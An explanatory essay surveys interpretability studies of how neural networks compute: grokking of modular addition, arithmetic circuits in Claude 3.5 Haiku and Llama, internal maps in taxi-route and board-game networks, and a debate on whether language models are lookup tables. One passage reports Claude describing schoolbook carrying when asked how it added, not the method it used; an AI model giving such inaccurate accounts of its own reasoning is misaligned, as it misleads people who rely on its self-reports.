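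A table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The network has roughly 230,000 parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could store five such tables. It begins by memorising, and soon gets every training pair right while doing badly on the pairs it wasn't trained on. After about 10,000 epochs, it gets nearly all of those right too.

By then the network is adding angles. For a chosen frequency k, it turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113 and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers with the school identity

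cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. A full turn brings an angle back to where it started, so the sum wraps around at 113 without any extra step. Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score of roughly

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the frequencies k.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, but with a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

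When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance. They also found that the angle method develops gradually while the network still does badly on new pairs. The sudden improvement comes later, when training removes the memorised answers.

### Why the rule replaces the table

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this replacement by what each solution costs. Their networks train with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, so the quantity that training minimises is

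prediction error + (α/2) × (parameter norm)².

The parameter norm is the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A more efficient solution gives equally confident answers with a smaller norm. Memorising another pair requires a larger norm, but the angle method already covers it. Likewise, each new destination makes the city's table longer but leaves the map unchanged. Memorising should therefore be more efficient for small training sets and the angle method more efficient for large ones, with a critical size in between.

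To study memorising alone, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers. The norm needed for a given level of confidence rose with the number of examples, whereas it stayed the same in networks that used the angle method.

They also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had learned. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks had learned the rule, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, even though the networks had seen no new or contradictory examples. The strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on this threshold. In another experiment, with training sets just above the estimated critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks ended up with a mixture of the two solutions. One of these got 83% of the new pairs right.

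The race that Song and Ye describe determines which solution appears first, and efficiency then determines which one survives further training. Neither effect depends on the network running out of storage. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because other researchers have seen grokking without weight decay. They suspect that ordinary training also favors efficient solutions, but more weakly.

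*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a later study of two-layer networks (2026), finds that frequencies compete within each neuron and that weight decay then removes the ones that lose. On this account, the network already contains a distorted version of the angle method before it answers new pairs correctly, so training does not simply replace a table with a rule.

Networks also differ in how widely they spread the method across their neurons. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that some simple networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule changed how many neurons carried out the same periodic computation, from a few to nearly all. A small, tidy mechanism may therefore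 reflect the training procedure more than the task.

In networks trained on modular multiplication, a simple rule can look like disorder. Researchers who analysed such networks found a dense mixture of frequencies with no obvious pattern, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a pattern appears when the numbers are put in a different order. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of a power of 3. Since 2 is the remainder of 3² and 6 is the remainder of 3³, their product is the remainder of 3⁵, which is 5. A network that stores the exponents can therefore multiply by adding them. For a modulus of 113, this requires storing 112 exponents instead of 12,544 products.

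### A small table inside a calculation

Language models also learn ordinary addition, although nobody trains them on that alone. When Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it runs two processes in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other retrieves the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

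The table of last digits needs only 100 entries, while a table for all pairs of numbers below 100 would need 10,000. Like Engram, it serves a larger calculation, but training formed it inside the ordinary layers. The model also uses it outside arithmetic exercises. To predict the year in a journal citation, for example, it can add the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, and get 1995. Replacing the stored "6 + 9" with "9 + 9" inside the model changes the year to 1998. When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model describes carrying the one, as taught in schools, rather than the method it used.

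*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* finds that addition is split in a similar way in other models. Some parts of the network mainly approximate the size of the answer, while others compute properties such as whether it is even or odd.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked whether a model adds differently when the numbers represent months. To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it arranges the months in a circle internally, which might suggest that it would answer by moving around that circle.

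When part of the model's internal state from the month question was copied into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Copying in the other direction turned 6 + 8 into February. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, took part in adding months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

These neurons form groups that each track the sum with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. If one group indicates that the sum is even and another that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, the sum must end in 4. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects to the phrase "the addition circuit" because the answer comes from several computations, each of which is ambiguous on its own.

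Llama's method is far from bounded-optimal for questions about months, because a much better one would fit in the network. Offsets of up to 12 months give only 144 questions, and a table of the answers would take 72 bytes. The model gets 82% of the questions right. Most of its mistakes occur when the answer passes the end of the year, and Feucht and colleagues found that it had often calculated the correct sum but failed to convert it into a month. Training produced a general method that works for many tasks but is less accurate on this one than a table would be. However, the network also uses the same parameters for many other purposes.

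### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a real counterpart of the city in the earlier examples. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, they represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. They trained transformers on routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. Some networks were trained on shortest routes, others on shortest routes on slightly altered maps, and others on random walks.

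Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found a shortest route for 97% of new trips. These results do not rule out a lookup table. A full table of first moves would have 21 million entries of 3 bits each. Storing it would take about 31 million parameters at 2 bits each, and the network had 89 million. The training routes also contained over 100 million moves, or about five for each possible pair of current intersection and destination. Although each test trip was new as a whole, many of its steps could have occurred in the middle of training trips.

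Vafa and colleagues therefore checked whether the networks treated the same place consistently. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.10 for shortest routes, 0.05 for altered ones and 0.50 for random walks. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

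Vafa and colleagues tested how well the networks handled detours by sometimes replacing the chosen move with the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability. With detours at 1% of moves, the shortest-route network completed 66% of its trips without an impossible move. At 10%, it completed only 6%. The random-walk network still completed about half its trips when 75% of moves were detours.

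### A map that the network sometimes misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network. From the network's internal activity, they could identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They could also identify the intersection a legal move leads to in 89% of cases.

The network also used this information. Beckmann and colleagues changed the position represented inside the network to a different intersection next to the destination. If the network relied on that position, it should make the move that leads from there to the destination. It did so in most trials for 94% of the intersections they could test. The network therefore has a world model even in the narrower sense, which requires the policy to use the stored predictions. It also has a "goal compass" that represents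 the direction of the destination. Without the compass, it still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

The network made impossible moves mainly because it lost track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity, called superposition. Most of the variation between the patterns fits in 244 dimensions. On long trips, the signal for the true intersection can become weak, and interference can then activate the pattern for a different intersection. The network then chooses a move that would be legal at that intersection but may be impossible at its actual position.

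Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so many of these mix-ups do no harm. This similarity makes the map more reliable here, although it may seem like a crude shortcut.

When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the signal for the correct intersection, the share of ordinary trips without an impossible move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The success rate on trips with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so the repair was partial. Still, the results show that a good internal map can look incoherent when researchers reconstruct it from a network's mistakes.

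The other networks still had poor maps. The one trained on shortest routes was the best at finding them, but had one of the worst maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections and recover 24% of moves. This network also had a goal compass, which is a useful shortcut in a city as regular as Manhattan. A compass can't find the way around every irregularity, so the network must have learned other patterns as well.

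Training on random walks may produce a better street map because the walks visit places that efficient routes avoid. But the random-walk network was also larger than the one trained on shortest routes and was trained on about 40 times as much data. The network trained on altered maps was as large as the random-walk network, yet its map was as poor as the shortest-route network's, which suggests that size was not the main reason.

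Size alone did not help among the random-walk networks either. A narrower network with the same number of layers succeeded on 78% of detour trips, and the wider one on 63%. The wider network could presumably have imitated the narrower one, so training failed to find the best program it could run.

### Planets without gravity

A network may have an accurate model for one purpose and still be unable to apply it to another. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by training networks on one task, giving them a few examples of a related task and studying how they filled in the rest. They call the result the network's inductive bias, the kind of pattern it tends to assume when the data fit more than one.

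They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The network's forces did not follow this law. A program that searched for the formula behind its answers found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the same procedure started from the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law.

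The network apparently predicts orbits without calculating forces. Kepler could also predict orbits accurately before Newton explained them. Training rewarded the network only for predicting the next position, and a pattern is enough for that.

However, the test measures what a network learns in further training, so it cannot show that the information is absent. The network might represent something equivalent to force in a form that the new training did not use. Even so, that representation would be of little use to anyone applying the network to new physics problems.

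### Boards and future moves

Board games give a clearer view because researchers know the exact state at every moment. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others trained transformers on sequences of moves in Othello, a game played with discs on a board of 64 squares. The networks received no picture of the board, but the researchers could recover its state from the networks' internal activity with a simple function. Neel Nanda and others found that this works best when each disc is described as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

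Editing the representation of the board also changes which moves the network predicts, so the representation has a causal role and is not just a by-product that an observer can read.

Training data mattered here too. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues compared one of these networks, trained on championship games, with another trained on artificial games. Both did well on the usual tests. But the championship network often failed to treat two openings that lead to the same board as equivalent, and it broke down when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves. The other network played almost perfectly whatever moves they forced. Championship games leave out most of the positions that the rules allow because good players avoid them, just as efficient drivers avoid most routes.

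In the later study of inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the complete board. Even when the reconstruction was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting moves and blurred others. The study also cites work that found "bags of heuristics" inside an Othello network, or many separate rules of thumb instead of one coherent model. These findings can be compatible, because local rules could together compute the state of each square accurately enough for a simple function to read it.

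A network can represent the current board without predicting what each move will do. The best evidence that networks make such predictions comes from chess. In 2024, Erik Jenner and others studied the network of Leela Chess Zero without its usual search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple function could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activity on the squares of those future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move.

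The network therefore seems to look ahead within a single forward pass, at least in some positions. This does not imply that it compares many possible futures as Stockfish does. Following one promising line takes much less computation, and the network may recognise that line partly from familiar patterns.

### Are language models large lookup tables?

In 2026, some writers on AI safety debated whether a language model is in effect a huge table of shallow circuits. On this view, the model selects the circuits that suit the current text, runs them and adds a token, without any general search or lasting plan. This would explain how language models can be so capable without relentlessly pursuing a goal. It would also be good for safety, because training might be able to check the circuits and remove the bad ones one by one. One speculative guess is that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer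 than a quadrillion circuits.

If the true number were close to a quadrillion, the circuits could not be separate entries, because at 3.6 bits per parameter there would be less than 0.004 bits of storage for each. They would have to share nearly all their parts, so removing one could affect many others.

Critics objected that people also rely on rules of thumb and have limited short-term memory, yet they can reason. They also argued that shallow circuits can in principle combine into any program, so we can't infer much about the whole from the simplicity of its parts. Circuits that behave well on familiar text may also combine badly on unfamiliar text, and then the optimistic conclusion about safety would not follow.

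Supporters of the view also underestimated a model's memory when they argued that each pass hands on only one token, which they put at about ten bits. Each pass can read internal results from earlier passes too, so the model has much more memory available than one token. The taxi network, for example, keeps track of its location by reading several of its past positions, which never appear in the text.

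Another critic pointed to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) as a sign that models learn more than shallow tricks. The reply was that a trigonometric method can itself be shallow, since a single layer is enough for modular addition. That seems right, but this shallow method also gives correct answers for thousands of pairs that were not in the network's training data, which weakens the comparison with a table.

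The circuits may also have more in common than separate table entries would. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes that information a model can put into words forms a shared workspace. It compares this to people, who can deliberately reason with only a small part of what their brains process.

Tom Cunningham's *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* uses similar words for a different claim. According to this theory, a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should then predict a model's failures better than a person's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. A typical person might be a little worse at chmess than at chess, while a typical language model would be far worse.

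This claim is about which new tasks a model can do (generalisation), while the idea of a table of circuits is about how the model does them (mechanism), so evidence for one need not support the other. For example, the random-walk taxi network has a faithful map but makes mistakes on unusually long trips, as Cunningham's theory would predict. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a literal table of last digits, but it can apply that table to astronomical measurements and journal citations as well as sums.

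Cunningham allows for rare tasks that a model can split into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia. This exception may be very broad, because almost any success could be described afterward as a combination of familiar steps. No training data contained a proof of VP ≠ VNP before AI systems found one in 2026, so under the theory, that proof must be such a combination. To test the theory, one would have to decide how similar two tasks are before seeing whether the model succeeds. This is hard to do for detours in Manhattan, for example, because every street and turn may be familiar even when the route is not.
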